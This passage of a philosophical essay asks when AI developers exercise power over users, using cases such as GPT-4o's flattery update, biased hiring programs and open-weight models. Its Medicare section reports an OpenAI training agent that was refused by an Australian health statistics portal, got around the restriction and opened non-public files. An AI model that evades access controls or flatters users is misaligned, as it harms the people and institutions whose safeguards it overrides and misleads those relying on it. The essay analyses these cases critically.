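Gilabert defines power as an agent's ability to voluntarily determine whether an outcome occurs. Someone who can bring about an outcome but cannot prevent it therefore doesn't have power over it in this sense. Similarly, Parietti counts violence as power only if the people who use it could decide not to. Gilabert also allows for degrees of power. Two tennis players may both be able to win a match, but the better player has more power over the result.

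For illustration, we can express the degree of control as a difference between two chances:

control = (chance of the effect if the controller tries to produce it) − (chance of the effect if the controller tries to prevent it)

The result is close to 1 if the controller can do as it likes, and close to 0 if its efforts make no difference. The following numbers are invented.

| Effect | Chance if the company tries to produce it | Chance if it tries to prevent it | Control |
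|---|---|---|---|
| At least one user in a town becomes fond of the chatbot | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| The chatbot praises an obviously bad business plan | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

Both effects will be very common if the company tries for them, but it has hardly any control over the fondness. People become fond of old cars and houseplants, and someone in the town will probably become fond of a chatbot however brusque it is. The company could nearly always have prevented the praise, however. So a critic who shows that an effect is widespread has not yet shown that the controllers had power over it.

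The chances depend on what we suppose the company knows. A company that has never thought about flattery might have little chance of preventing it, and a judge who used the company's actual knowledge would find that it had very little control. She should calculate the chances using the knowledge the company could reasonably have obtained. Otherwise its ignorance would make it look less powerful, and it would again benefit from failing to investigate.

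The measure also goes wrong when several agents act together. Abizadeh describes three assassins who push a car over a cliff with their victim in the boot. Any two of them could do it without the third, so each has a control of zero over whether the car goes over, although together they have complete control. Abizadeh's solution is that each is a partial cause and has power *with* the others. Three companies whose chatbots all tell the same man to leave his job could be in this position. A judge should measure their control as a group before accepting any one company's defence that it made no difference.

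In an example from Goldman that Abizadeh also discusses, a farmer has a machine that can make it rain on a dry day but cannot stop rain that is coming anyway. Her control over the rain is 1 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one. Abizadeh argues that she may still exercise power on the wet day if she had resolved to use the machine in case no rain came, since she made sure of getting what she wanted. The measure doesn't capture this, because nothing she did that day could have made a difference.

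The fact that someone had control doesn't show that they used it. The driver with the phone could easily have hit the cyclist on purpose, and could almost certainly have missed her if he had tried. His control was close to 1, but it still sounds wrong to say that he exercised power over her.

### A flattering model made by accident

Suppose a developer could have built a flattering model on purpose but built one by accident. One might say the developer exercised no power, because it never used its ability to build such a model. One might instead say that it used that ability unknowingly, or that the power it used was a different one, the power to release a system to a great many people, and the flattery was a side effect.

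The idea that it used the ability without knowing is attractive because people often use their abilities that way. A woman who grew up speaking Polish may answer her mother in Polish without noticing that she has changed language. Gilabert says that people may likewise wield power unconsciously, because their choices and intentions need not be conscious.

But her knowledge of Polish guides every word she says. By contrast, a locksmith who knows the combination of a safe might dial it by chance while dusting, and so open the door. He has the ability to open the safe, and he does open it, but he does not use that ability, because his knowledge of the combination has nothing to do with how he moves the cloth.

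By OpenAI's account, the company was like the locksmith, because users' ratings guided the training and what its staff knew about flattery gave them a reason to avoid it. The verdict would change if the engineers had been using that knowledge without admitting it, for example by choosing reward signals they knew from earlier models would make a chatbot ingratiating. Nobody has produced evidence of this. Gilabert's remark about unconscious choices doesn't help the accuser, because the claim that someone made an unconscious choice also needs evidence.

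OpenAI may still have exercised power. The referee who runs into a striker isn't using a referee's power, but a referee who sends off the wrong player is. In March 2014 Andre Marriner sent off Arsenal's Kieran Gibbs in a match at Chelsea for a handball by his team-mate Alex Oxlade-Chamberlain. Marriner did not want to punish an innocent player, but Gibbs had to leave the pitch because Marriner had used a referee's power on him.

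The GPT-4o update is more like the mistaken red card than the collision. OpenAI deliberately used its power to change how ChatGPT spoke to everyone who had the default model, and the change turned out to include flattery that the company had not wanted. Because OpenAI knew it was using power over its users, they can ask what right it had to alter their conversations, though they can't truthfully say that it chose to flatter them.

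On this answer, someone must intend to use the power but need not intend the particular effect. This also explains why it is odd to call the driver's accident an exercise of power. He was using his ability to drive to get somewhere, and the cyclist happened to be on the road. He wasn't doing anything *to* her, whereas Marriner was doing something to Gibbs. In the hiring case, the supermarket chain was using its power to turn people away. A woman who missed an interview because she had cared for her father was subject to that power, even though nobody at the chain had thought about carers.

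Abizadeh would probably object that this counts too much. He agrees that people can exercise power by producing effects they did not intend, but only if they favour the effects in a way that helps to explain what they did. He gives two ways of meeting this condition. In one, the effect is an instance of something the agent wants more generally. Abizadeh imagines a film producer who uses his control over actresses' careers to coerce them into sex, and whose crimes also make women on the set afraid to question his artistic judgement. The producer did not commit the crimes to cause this fear, but he likes it, and it fits the general wish to subordinate women that led him to commit them. Abizadeh therefore concludes that the producer exercised power in causing it. The crimes also led to the producer's imprisonment, but he did not favour that effect in this way.

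The other way is for the agent to favour a whole package of results, including that his own power brings them about. Abizadeh's examples include a tyrant who cares only about obeying his religious adviser and gives no thought to his subjects, and industrial "disrupters" who want to muck around and see what happens. A developer that released an untested model just to see what people would do with it would be such a disrupter. On Abizadeh's account, the developer could be exercising power in producing whatever followed, even though it intended none of the particular results.

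OpenAI doesn't clearly meet either condition. It wanted people to approve of ChatGPT's answers, and some of the flattery brought approval, but its rules discouraged flattery, whereas the film producer liked the fear. It also doesn't look much like a disrupter, since it withdrew the whole package within days of learning what was in it. On Abizadeh's account, OpenAI probably caused the flattery without exercising power.

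But the same reasoning seems to imply that Marriner didn't exercise power over Gibbs, because he wouldn't have sent Gibbs off if he had known who had handled the ball. Abizadeh could reply that Marriner favoured sending off the man in front of him, whoever that was. But OpenAI also favoured releasing the model in front of it, and wanted the release to change people's conversations. If a referee can exercise power despite a mistake about the player, it is hard to see why a developer couldn't do so despite a mistake about the model.

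Which power someone was using depends on how we describe what they did. The cyclist's lawyer could say that the driver was using his power to send a ton of metal along a road full of other people, and OpenAI's lawyer could say that the company was only using its power to copy files onto servers. A judge should describe the act as the controllers understood it, and their own documents are usually the best evidence of that. OpenAI wrote in its April post that the update was meant to improve the model's default personality. It was therefore using its power over how ChatGPT talks to its users, and the flattery was a change in how ChatGPT talked to them.

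The same description limits who was subject to the power. Suppose ChatGPT praised a man's plan to sell the family car, he sold it, and his wife had to take the bus to work. OpenAI used its power over his conversations but used no power on her. She suffered from her husband's decision, which the company had influenced. She may have a good complaint about carelessness, and the foreseeability test may count the effect on her as an exercise of power, but her case is weaker than his under the ability test.

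### Profits that nobody planned

Some unintended effects make money for the controllers. A company may welcome extra daily visits like those in OpenAI's trial even if it never planned them. Some political scientists would call such effects luck, though they look like a benefit of power.

The political theorist Brian Barry used probabilities to draw the distinction, as Steven Lukes and LaDawn Haglund explain in *Power and Luck*. Luck is the chance of getting what you want without trying, and "decisiveness" is the increase in that chance if you try. Suppose a café has a 60 per cent chance of a profitable summer if the owner does nothing special, and 80 per cent if she advertises. Her luck is 0.6 and her decisiveness is 0.2. According to Barry, the more opposition she can overcome by trying, the more power she has. A country whose interests happen to match those of the United States gets its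 way more often than one whose interests don't, but this makes it luckier, not more powerful. Barry's decisiveness resembles the measure of control used here, except that he compares trying to get a result with not trying, rather than with trying to prevent it.

Barry returned to the point in *The Uses of 'Power'* (1988), his review of Morriss's book. Abizadeh quotes him distinguishing people who do well by exercising power from "the passive beneficiaries of the activities of others". Keith Dowding went further and argued that luck can be systematic, because the structure of society regularly gives some groups what they want. Owners of capital, for instance, benefit from elected governments' fear of an economic slump, whether or not they lobby anyone. Dowding's aim was partly to stop people from assuming that whoever gains from an arrangement must have brought it about.

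Lukes and Haglund accept that power must be shown, not assumed, and that people can benefit from something without having power over it, but they deny that "luck" is a good name for such benefits. Somebody who wins a lottery is lucky, but if the same people win every year, we want to know who runs the lottery, and calling them systematically lucky doesn't answer that question. Lukes and Haglund also reject Dowding's requirement that power involve deliberately trying to change what others do. Investors who move their money may put strangers out of work without thinking of them, and Lukes and Haglund see no reason to deny that this is power.

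They are right that "luck" explains very little, but their own view doesn't tell a judge how to recognise power when nobody was trying to exercise it. Abizadeh's test is whether the outcome would change if the beneficiary's preferences changed. If a neighbour happens to splash water on your parched garden, you have merely benefited. If she does it to win your favour, and would stop if you preferred a dry garden, you have a kind of power over the watering even though you never asked for it. Even a reliable supply of clean tap water is only a benefit, because the pipes would go on delivering water if you came to prefer another drink.

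People who get what they want without acting have what Abizadeh calls "elicitory" power. A mafia boss has it when his men carry out his wishes before he has expressed them. Abizadeh says such people *wield* power, and he keeps the word "exercise" for what people do through intentional actions.

Suppose nobody has told the engineers at a software company to make its chatbot habit-forming, but they know that their managers are pleased when daily visits rise. Given two versions of the model, they choose the one that people return to more often. The managers may not know that flattery brings people back. But if the engineers had known that the managers preferred short visits, they would have chosen the other version. The extra visits depend on what the managers want, so the managers didn't get them by luck.

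The extra visits were therefore luck in Barry's sense if OpenAI would still have released the update had people in the trial liked it just as much but returned less often. If it would have held that version back, the visits were not luck, regardless of what anyone intended about flattery. OpenAI has not said how much weight it gave to patterns of use when it decided to release the update.

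## What changes once the effect is known

An effect that was not an exercise of power when the controller was unaware of it may become one once the controller knows about it and lets it continue. Suppose the supermarket chain starts ranking applicants in March, and in June a clerk shows the managers that the program gives lower rankings to people who took years off to care for a parent. The managers are busy and keep the program until the autumn. The chain rejects one carer in May and another in July. The program ranked both in the same way, but by July the managers knew about the effect and had let it continue.

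From 3 June, the chain knows about the effect, so a judge no longer has to ask what it could have found out. The discovery makes less difference under the will test. The managers willed the program's continued use, but the low rankings are still a side effect, like the slower ambulances, unless the managers find them convenient and keep the program partly for that reason.

Under the ability test, knowledge matters most when the effect falls on outsiders. The driver who looked at his phone wasn't doing anything *to* the cyclist. Similarly, a haulier whose lorries are cracking the walls of a cottage is only using the road until the cottage's owner writes to him about the damage. If he reads her letter and keeps the route, he has made a decision about her house, and she can ask what right he had to make it.

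### When doing nothing counts

A company that leaves a faulty chatbot in service is, strictly speaking, still acting, because its computers keep answering people. Lukes observes on page 77 that the difference between acting and not acting can be only a matter of wording, since abstaining can be described as failing to vote and voting as failing to abstain. Not warning anyone about the fault is a clearer case of inaction.

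The political scientist Nelson Polsby, whom Lukes quotes, thought it hopeless to study power through things that don't happen. Every event has infinitely many alternatives, and a researcher can pick whichever suits his politics. A critic could likewise blame a chatbot company for any of the countless things it fails to do.

Lukes replies on page 53 that a failure to act can have consequences we can specify, because we can say what would have happened if the agent had acted. On page 77 he adds that the agent must have been able to intervene, the failure must have had significant effects, and people must be able to hold the agent responsible for it, given what they normally expect. A lifeguard who watches a swimmer drown meets all these conditions. A hotel guest who can't swim doesn't, because he couldn't have helped. Neither does a lifeguard whose swimmer died of a heart attack before anyone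 could have reached him. A sunbather who swims well could have saved the drowning swimmer too, but people disagree about whether she is responsible for not doing so.

A judge can settle many disputes about responsibility by looking at expectations that existed before the failure. For example, a contract may require the developer to report faults, or the company may have withdrawn an earlier model over a similar fault.

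### The silence in Gary

Lukes's main example of power through inaction is US Steel's silence about the dirty air in Gary. The company had built the town and was responsible for its prosperity. For a long time nobody made the air a political issue, because people anticipated how the company would react. One campaigner recalled that its executives would agree that the pollution was terrible but never do anything "one way or the other". He wished there had been a fight. The issue eventually emerged, largely because the federal or state government threatened to act, and even then US Steel influenced the content of the new rules without acting.

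The executives knew about the smoke, it came from their own company's works, and they could have taken a public position on it. It is harder to establish whether their silence made a difference. East Chicago acted sooner, but it also lacked Gary's strong party organisation, which might partly explain the difference in timing. Crenson's comparison of 51 cities makes this explanation somewhat less likely. Strong parties generally discouraged cities from taking up air pollution, but they tended to help the issue where industry had a reputation for power, as it did in Gary.

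Lukes also assumes that the air could have been cleaned without job losses. If the only way to stop the smoke had been to close the works, many people in Gary might have chosen to live with it, and the company's silence would have mattered less.

US Steel's smoke harmed people's health, and its silence helped keep them from doing anything about the pollution. An AI company can leave a fault in place without discouraging anyone from complaining, but some customers may keep quiet anyway. Suppose a librarian notices that the library's chatbot recommends very few local authors, but says nothing because she fears losing the company's discount. Lukes would see this as a sign of the company's power, though he warns on page 78 that such fears can be misplaced. If the company would have welcomed her complaint, her silence is poor evidence that it *exercised* power over her.

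### Dating the discovery and listing the options

A judge first needs to know when the effect was discovered. The best date is when somebody in the organisation first had evidence good enough to act on, such as a tester's record of how to reproduce the fault. One angry message among millions is too early, and the board meeting at which the directors discuss the fault is usually too late. Each controller has its own date. The developer of a hiring program may learn of a fault in May, while a supermarket chain that uses the program learns of it only in August because the developer told nobody.

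She then lists what each controller could do from its own date.

| Option | Developer that runs the system itself | Developer that has published the model for download | Deployer using another firm's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw | Switch it off or restore an older version | Stop new downloads; existing copies keep working | Stop using it |
| Patch | Change the model or its standing instructions | Publish a corrected version, which people may ignore | Change the settings, if the developer allows it |
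| Warn | Notify everyone who uses it | Make a public announcement | Tell the people affected, and the developer |
| Limit | Remove a feature or block some uses | Forbid some uses in the licence, with little means of enforcing it | Keep it away from certain decisions |

Finally, she compares this list with what the controllers did, allowing for the time each step takes. OpenAI took about a day to restore the earlier version of GPT-4o, and the flattery users received during those hours didn't result from a decision to let it continue. But a company that needs three months to repair a model can usually warn people in an afternoon, so the time needed for the repair doesn't excuse a failure to warn them.

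### When a repair is difficult

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, so that anyone can download a copy and run it. Suppose a thousand schools use such a model to mark essays, and in October its developer learns that the model marks down children who write in short sentences. The developer can close the download page, publish a corrected version and announce the fault, but it can't change the copies on the schools' computers and probably has no list of the schools. If it does everything it can, it isn't exercising power through the low marks in November, although it may have exercised power by releasing the model if the fault was foreseeable at the time. A school that reads the announcement and keeps using the old copy has made its own choice. If the developer leaves the old version on its page, it has also made a choice about every school that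 later downloads it.

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its later options, so we can reasonably expect it to do more testing beforehand than for a model it can switch off. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that Australia's planned AI rules include compulsory evaluation of open models. This would help most if the evaluation took place while the developer could still withhold the model.

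A repair can also hurt people. Suppose a health service's chatbot wrongly reassures 40 out of every 10,000 people who describe chest pain. The only available patch reduces this to 5, but sends 600 more healthy people to hospital. A judge should compare the old version with the patched one, since no perfect chatbot was available. If the service keeps the old version, it exercises power over the 35 people whom the patch would have helped, even though nobody can name them. If it installs the patch, it exercises power over the 600. It may have good reasons for either decision, but those reasons bear on whether it used its power well, not on whether it had a choice. It might also limit the chatbot by having a nurse ring everyone who mentions chest pain, if it has enough nurses.

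A deployer often has to wait for someone else to fix the AI. The dentist whose booking assistant began congratulating patients on putting off treatment can't retrain the model. But once a patient has shown her one of the messages, she can have a receptionist take the bookings or warn her patients to ignore the praise. If she does neither for three weeks, she is exercising power over them, which she wasn't doing on the first morning. If the developer already knew and kept quiet, it also prolonged the time in which she couldn't protect her patients.

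### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was training models to answer questions about Australian health data and government spending. One of them was working by itself as an agent. According to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*, a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, denied the agent's request for information. The agent got around the restriction and opened files that were not public. The portal held aggregated statistics, and OpenAI says it found no evidence of access to patients' records.

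*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that documents tabled in the Australian parliament date the access to the early morning of 19 June. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, on 10 September.

OpenAI did not know about the access when it happened, so a judge should assess it separately from the delay in reporting it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes the company's statement that its models "took actions we did not intend". If that is true, the access fails the will test. Under the ability test, the access resembles the driver's accident more than the referee's mistake, since OpenAI was using its power over the agent to train it, not to do anything to Services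 Australia.

The foreseeability test is harder to apply, because it depends on what OpenAI's tests had shown by June. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, which was a reason to watch it closely. It had also failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body before it tried the portal, so a monitor that stopped agents after such attempts might have prevented the access. Developers will find it harder to say they were surprised in future. The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* reports that Australia's cybersecurity agency now lists the "unintended actions of AI agents" among the new threats.

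The delay lasted at least 29 days, from 12 August to 10 September. OpenAI could still have warned Services Australia during that time, even though withdrawing the agent would not have undone the access. The agency had not noticed anything and could not fix a weakness it didn't know about. Its staff saw the email on 11 September, and by 14 September they were investigating and strengthening the portal's security, which they could have started doing in August if OpenAI had warned them then.

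OpenAI had no clear legal duty to send that warning. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that notification was at their discretion. But people can reasonably expect a company whose agent has broken into a government website to tell the government. OpenAI conceded part of this in its apology of 29 September: "We also should have handled our response better" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026).

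OpenAI may have spent some of those 29 days checking the finding, and a judge should allow for that. During the remaining days, OpenAI exercised power over Services Australia by Lukes's standard, because it could have given the warning, its silence left the portal exposed, and the agent was its own. The ability test also requires that somebody used the company's control over the information. If a manager decided to hold the warning back, OpenAI used that control. If the report sat in a queue because nobody knew whose job it was to warn the Australian government, the company was negligent, but it is hard to say that anyone exercised power.

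The public evidence suggests that the delay came from muddle, but doesn't prove it. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, drawing on the BBC, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged problems with the company's protocols. But *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, from the news aggregator HeadTopics, says that Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister in September, about a week before the formal notice. If Altman knew about the access by then and kept quiet, the delay looks much more like a decision, but no published evidence shows that he did.

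The government was slow too. Services Australia took almost 36 hours to see the email, and the prime minister's office didn't hear of the incident until nine days after OpenAI sent the email. OpenAI bears some of the blame, because it wrote to a mailbox for security tips from the public. Ministers later called the disclosure "inadequate", though Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the incident as minor in terms of personal privacy.

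On 10 November 2026 the government published the 18 recommendations of a rapid review, but not its findings. One is that officials consider a criminal offence for a developer whose model does harm and that "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". This covers the developer's duties before it knows of any particular incident. For what happens afterwards, another recommendation is that the government consider compulsory reporting of AI incidents within a fixed time. Albanese presented compulsory reporting as settled, but parliament will not see the legislation until 2027. A fixed deadline would make delays like OpenAI's easier to judge, because the company would have to explain any day beyond it.

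### Is every tolerated side effect an exercise of power?

Someone may object that if tolerating a known effect can be an exercise of power, then companies exercise power whenever they leave anything alone. A café owner knows that vegetarians cross the street to avoid the smell of frying bacon. A chatbot's developer hears that its users write longer emails, which their colleagues find tiresome. Both could change these effects but choose not to.

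Lukes's conditions exclude many such cases. Crossing the street is too small a burden to count, and nobody expects the developer to take responsibility for the length of other people's emails. The objection loses its force when an effect is serious, the agent could prevent it, and people have reason to expect that agent to do so. A company that affects hundreds of millions of people probably exercises power in many ways, and saying so is not an accusation. We still have to judge which effects are serious, and people will disagree about some of them.

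A developer may be unable to fix every fault it knows about. Suppose it knows of 2,000 and has enough engineers to fix 50 a month. It could fix any one of them this month, so a judge who considered each fault separately would wrongly conclude that it could have fixed them all. The judge should ask how the developer decided which faults to fix first. If it always puts paying customers' complaints ahead of harm to outsiders, it is exercising power over those outsiders by the way it orders repairs.

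A company that looks hard for faults will know about more of them than a careless rival. Even if a judge applies the foreseeability test to both, the careful company may fear that its records will be used against it. The Australian review suggested legal protections for developers who report incidents and near misses, which would give them less reason to avoid looking for faults.

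## If it is not their exercise, whose power is it?

A judge can apply all of these tests and still find that the controllers did not exercise power. Suppose a company runs a chatbot that helps people practise Spanish, and some students become shy of speaking to Spaniards because the chatbot is so much more patient than people are. Nobody at the company wanted this, knew about it or had a reason to look for it. The students may still want to know whose power changed them. It might be the chatbot's, or nobody's. Or the company might have a power over the students that it did not use here, and they might object to its having that power.

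### The system's own power

Lazar thinks a computer system can hold power itself. His rough rule is that A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, A could do otherwise, and no other agent effectively controls A. A car-park barrier doesn't qualify, because it applies rules that somebody wrote, and the driver it stops is subject to the people who installed it. A system may qualify if it has learned its behaviour from data and works too fast, and on too large a scale, for its designers to control it. Lazar calls ChatGPT and Anthropic's chatbot Claude "pretty clear cases" of systems that exercise power over their users. He thinks a system can exercise power without being conscious or open to blame.

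Lazar says that if the people who design or deploy a system keep effective control of it, the power is theirs. The answer then depends largely on what counts as effective control. OpenAI did not choose or read each answer that GPT-4o gave in April 2025, but it could change how the model talked in general, and it restored an earlier version in about a day. We would normally call that control, just as we would say that an editor controls a newspaper without having read every article. On this reading, OpenAI effectively controls ChatGPT, so ChatGPT is not a clear case of a system with its own power.

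Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, is more cautious. In a footnote he says that a person's relations with a bot are "(thus far) reducible" to relations with the people who design or deploy it, and that generative AI may change this. If he is right, a student who talks to the Spanish chatbot is dealing with the company, and any power over her is the company's.

It is also unclear whether a chatbot could do otherwise. Lukes, in his dialogue with Hayward, says that agents have "two-way powers", meaning that it is up to them whether they act. A chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, but that doesn't show it has these powers, since a die has none and also lands differently each time. A chatbot is somewhere between a die and an agent, because it will usually be harsh about your poem if you ask it to be. It is harder to say whether it could have held back its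 flattery without being asked, since the training that made it flatter people also shaped whatever might have restrained it.

The condition about control may be too strict in any case. A branch manager has power over her cashiers even though head office can overrule her or sack her. If a chatbot is like the manager, it and the company can both have power over the same student, so finding that the chatbot has power does not clear the company.

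Lukes would not accept that the chatbot has any power. In the preface that Circus Bazaar published, he gives several reasons for attributing social power only to human agents. We hold the powerful responsible, and we assume that their power advances their interests. He also draws on an argument by Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans that large AI models are a social technology, like libraries or markets. Social technologies organise what people know, but have no idea of truth and falsity and develop no goals of their own. Lukes adds that AI models lack independent judgment, the capacity to stand back and distinguish what is moral from what is merely customary.

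The comparison with a library suits a chatbot that answers questions, but not the agent that got around the Medicare portal's restrictions, because libraries don't get around restrictions. Requiring independent judgment also seems too strict, since a border guard who has never questioned a rule still has power over travellers. The point about responsibility is more persuasive. People who complain about power want somebody to answer for it, and a chatbot can apologise but can't compensate anyone or decide how its developer will train the next version.

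*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) takes the opposite view. It argues that certain advanced AI systems have become "de facto centers of power" and that we should treat them as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. It describes this as a functional claim, which does not require AI to be conscious or a person. We already treat companies as actors because of their position and effects, although nobody thinks a company has feelings. The paper cites Lukes's book when it calls AI systems power-wielding entities in their own right, which is odd given what he says about machines.

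One of their reasons is that these systems shape society in ways that nobody can fully predict or trace to a single person. But the same is true of a traffic jam. When we can't trace an effect to one person, several people may have produced it together, like the assassins who pushed the car over the cliff, or it may have no author. The comparison with companies is also weaker than it looks, because a company makes its decisions through people who can listen to a complaint, and it has property that a court can take.

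The functional view is still useful to a regulator who wants to know what shapes public opinion, because she should include chatbots among the influences. It helps less when she has to decide who must answer for a particular effect, because even if the Spanish students prove that the chatbot holds the power, they will still have to raise the matter with the company.

### Nobody's power

In John Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath*, a tenant farmer threatens to shoot the tractor driver who has come to knock down his house. The driver says his orders come from the bank, and the bank's orders come from the East. The farmer asks whom he can shoot, and the driver replies, "Maybe there's nobody to shoot." Hayward and Lukes took the title of their dialogue from this scene because they disagree about whether power can exist without anyone wielding it.

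Hayward thinks there can be power that no one exercises. Laws, norms and institutions limit what people can do, much as a landlord does. She calls such structures "codified and institutionalized human actions" and thinks students of power should study those that impose serious, unequal and avoidable limits.

Hayward's best example starts with officials who plainly exercised power. From the 1930s, the US Federal Housing Administration guaranteed home loans on terms that let many white families buy a house for the first time. It gave good ratings only to racially segregated neighbourhoods. Up to the early 1960s, it insured the mortgages on nearly a third of new American housing, and less than 2 per cent of those mortgages went to African Americans. By the time Hayward wrote, no government agency was discriminating in this way. But the programme had given white homeowners an interest in keeping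 their neighbourhoods as they were, and local control over zoning and taxes let them act on it, so the pattern the officials had helped to create continued.

Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose every supermarket chain in a region trains its own hiring program on its managers' past decisions, and those managers used to pass over people who had taken time off to care for a parent. The managers have since retired. A woman who cared for her father now applies to nine chains, and all nine programs rank her near the bottom. Each chain has turned away one applicant, but together they have shut her out of the only work she has experience in.

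Hayward would call this power. She notes that in American discrimination cases under Chief Justice Warren, a pattern of discriminatory effects was enough for a remedy, whereas later courts required evidence of intent to discriminate. The later rule would make it much harder to hold the nine chains liable.

Lukes agrees that structures limit people, but he doesn't want to call structures powerful. If agents are so constrained that they cannot act differently, he says, they merely pass on the structure's effects. He also fears that talk of structures helps the powerful to escape responsibility by "blaming the system". After Hurricane Katrina, the cover of *Time* called the disaster a "system failure", and when people tried to establish who had failed, some politicians dismissed this as a blame game. Hayward concedes the danger but also warns that if nobody counts as powerful, the many people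 who could change a bad arrangement together may conclude that it has nothing to do with them.

Lazar admits that it may be good English to use "power" for structures as well as agents, but he reserves the word for agents. He argues that we already have other terms for what structures do to people's prospects, such as "unfair distribution", but no other word for the relation between someone who decides and someone who has to live with the decision. He still wants to study structures, since they often explain why one person has power over another.

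Whether we attribute the power to agents or to structures may be partly a choice of vocabulary. According to *Agency and structure* (2008), both kinds of account can be true of the same events, and our choice between them reflects what we want to know and whom we want to hold responsible. Bates (2010), however, argues in *Re-structuring Power* that some cases fit neither Lukes's framework nor Hayward's.

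A judge can make some progress by dividing the case. Each of the nine chains could have corrected its own program, so each may have exercised power over the woman when it rejected her. No single chain could have ended her exclusion from the whole trade, so that wider effect was structural unless the chains could have acted together or a government could have made them. Lukes accepts such a division, saying that an explanation should appeal to power to the extent that somebody could realistically have made a significant difference, and to structure for the rest.

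The division also exposes bad excuses. A deployer may blame the developer, who blames the training data, which came from millions of strangers. Steinbeck's driver was at the end of such a chain, but he could have refused the job at the cost of his wages, and the bank could have given the tenants another year. With GPT-4o the chain is very short. Thousands of people may have pressed the thumbs-up button under flattering answers, but OpenAI, not those users, decided how much their approval would count in training.

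The Spanish students' shyness is a more plausible case of an effect that comes from nobody's power. Even so, someone may still have to act on it. Hayward (2006), in *On power and responsibility*, judges power relations by how much the people affected can help shape them. By that standard, the students could ask for a say in how the chatbot teaches, regardless of who made them shy.

### Power that the controllers hold without using it

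A referee who never sends anybody off still has the power to do so, and the players may reasonably care about who appointed him. Political philosophers in the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome, have built a theory of freedom on this kind of concern. Weber used the word "domination" for rule through commands or through control of what people need, but republicans use it for being subject to another's uncontrolled power, whether or not that power is used. Their standard example is a slave with a kind master. He may live for years without a beating or an unwelcome order, but he is not free, because the master could change his mind tomorrow.

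Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, a dissertation at Delft University of Technology, sets out the two best-known versions of the idea. For the philosopher Philip Pettit, someone dominates you if he can interfere in your choices and nothing forces him to take account of your interests when he does. Frank Lovett gives three conditions:

- You depend on the relationship, in the sense that leaving it would cost you something you value.
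- The other party has more power over you than you have over it.
- It can use that power arbitrarily, because no effective rules, procedures or goals known to everyone concerned hold it back.

Each condition is a matter of degree, so domination is too. Maas illustrates the last condition with a museum guard. If the guard throws a visitor out for touching a painting, he is applying a rule she knew. If he throws her out for no reason, and the manager dismisses her complaint, his power over her is arbitrary.

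Maas argues that the people who develop and deploy AI dominate those it affects, or at least are in a position to. The argument starts from the claim that someone has power over you if you depend on them to reach your goal. A woman who wants a loan needs the bank's approval, and if the bank uses a program to assess her, she depends on the people who built the program and the people who use it.

Maas next turns to accountability and points to the technical limits of AI systems. A model that learns from data may behave in ways nobody designed, and even its developers may be unable to explain a particular result. The bank's model may have learned to reject people from the woman's postcode because the bank turned down most of their earlier applications. If nobody can tell her this, she can't contest it, and it is hard to say who should answer for it. Maas adds that society gives developers a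 good deal of freedom to innovate and the people affected few ways to object.

This argument may seem to prove the opposite of what Maas intends. The kind master's power is frightening because he can do whatever he likes with his slave. A developer that can't explain its own model is much less able to do as it likes, so it is unclear how this lack of control could make it more dominating.

The answer is that "uncontrolled" is ambiguous. In the republican sense, power is uncontrolled when the people subject to it can't check it, whether or not its holder can steer it. An opaque model makes the results harder for the bank to steer and even harder for the applicant to challenge, while the bank can still decide whether to use the program at all. Maas's argument therefore works well for the decisions to build, release and keep a system, but less well for a single strange result that nobody chose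 or could have prevented, which is more like an accident.

On this theory, people can complain even if a judge finds that nobody exercised power over them. The Spanish students can say that the company is free to change their teacher overnight, without asking them or giving reasons. They could say the same if the chatbot had made them bolder or had not affected them at all. ChatGPT's users had the same complaint in the month before the April update as they did while it was in place.

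Neither compensation nor a promise to be careful answers this complaint. Maas recommends audits by outsiders, because a company that checks itself keeps all of its power. Maas also wants the people affected to be able to contest decisions while a system is still in development. Competition helps too, because a borrower who can go to another bank depends less on the first one, and a student who can switch Spanish courses in an afternoon is hardly dominated. But it rarely helps benefit claimants, who usually have nowhere else to apply.

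It is hard to tell from the theory when domination begins. The philosopher Dorothea Gädeke asks whether a mugger in a park dominates his victim. She says he doesn't if the victim can go to the police and expect them to act, because the mugger has merely seized an opportunity. He does if the victim belongs to a group whose complaints nobody takes seriously. Maas raises a similar difficulty about a system for allocating childcare benefits in the Netherlands. If the system already dominates a Dutch adult who has no children but may have some later, then nearly everyone is subject to domination by nearly everything. If it dominates only people whose applications it is handling, that contradicts the theory's main idea, that unused power matters.

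Maas concludes that the root of the problem is an economic order that lets innovators release systems with few restrictions. That seems right about much of the technology industry, but it shifts part of the complaint from the company to the legislators who could restrain it. A judge ruling on one company and one effect can find that the company holds unchecked power over its users, but she can't infer from this that the effect was an exercise of that power.

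### Shedding power by losing control

Under Lazar's condition, the controllers hold the power only while they have effective control, which has the awkward consequence that they can get rid of the power by losing control. A developer that understands its model thoroughly would have power over the people who use it, but a reckless rival that has released a model it can't steer would have none. The measure of control used in the ability test gives the same result.

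We can avoid most of this paradox by separating the effect from the decision to release. A man who pushes a boulder off a cliff above a road cannot control its fall, but he could have chosen not to push it. Similarly, a developer that can no longer steer its system could have chosen not to release it. By releasing it, the developer used its power to expose people to something it knew it might be unable to control. Lazar himself says that we should consider the risks A exposes B to when we measure A's power. On this view, everyone exposed to the risk can object to the decision, including people who were not harmed.

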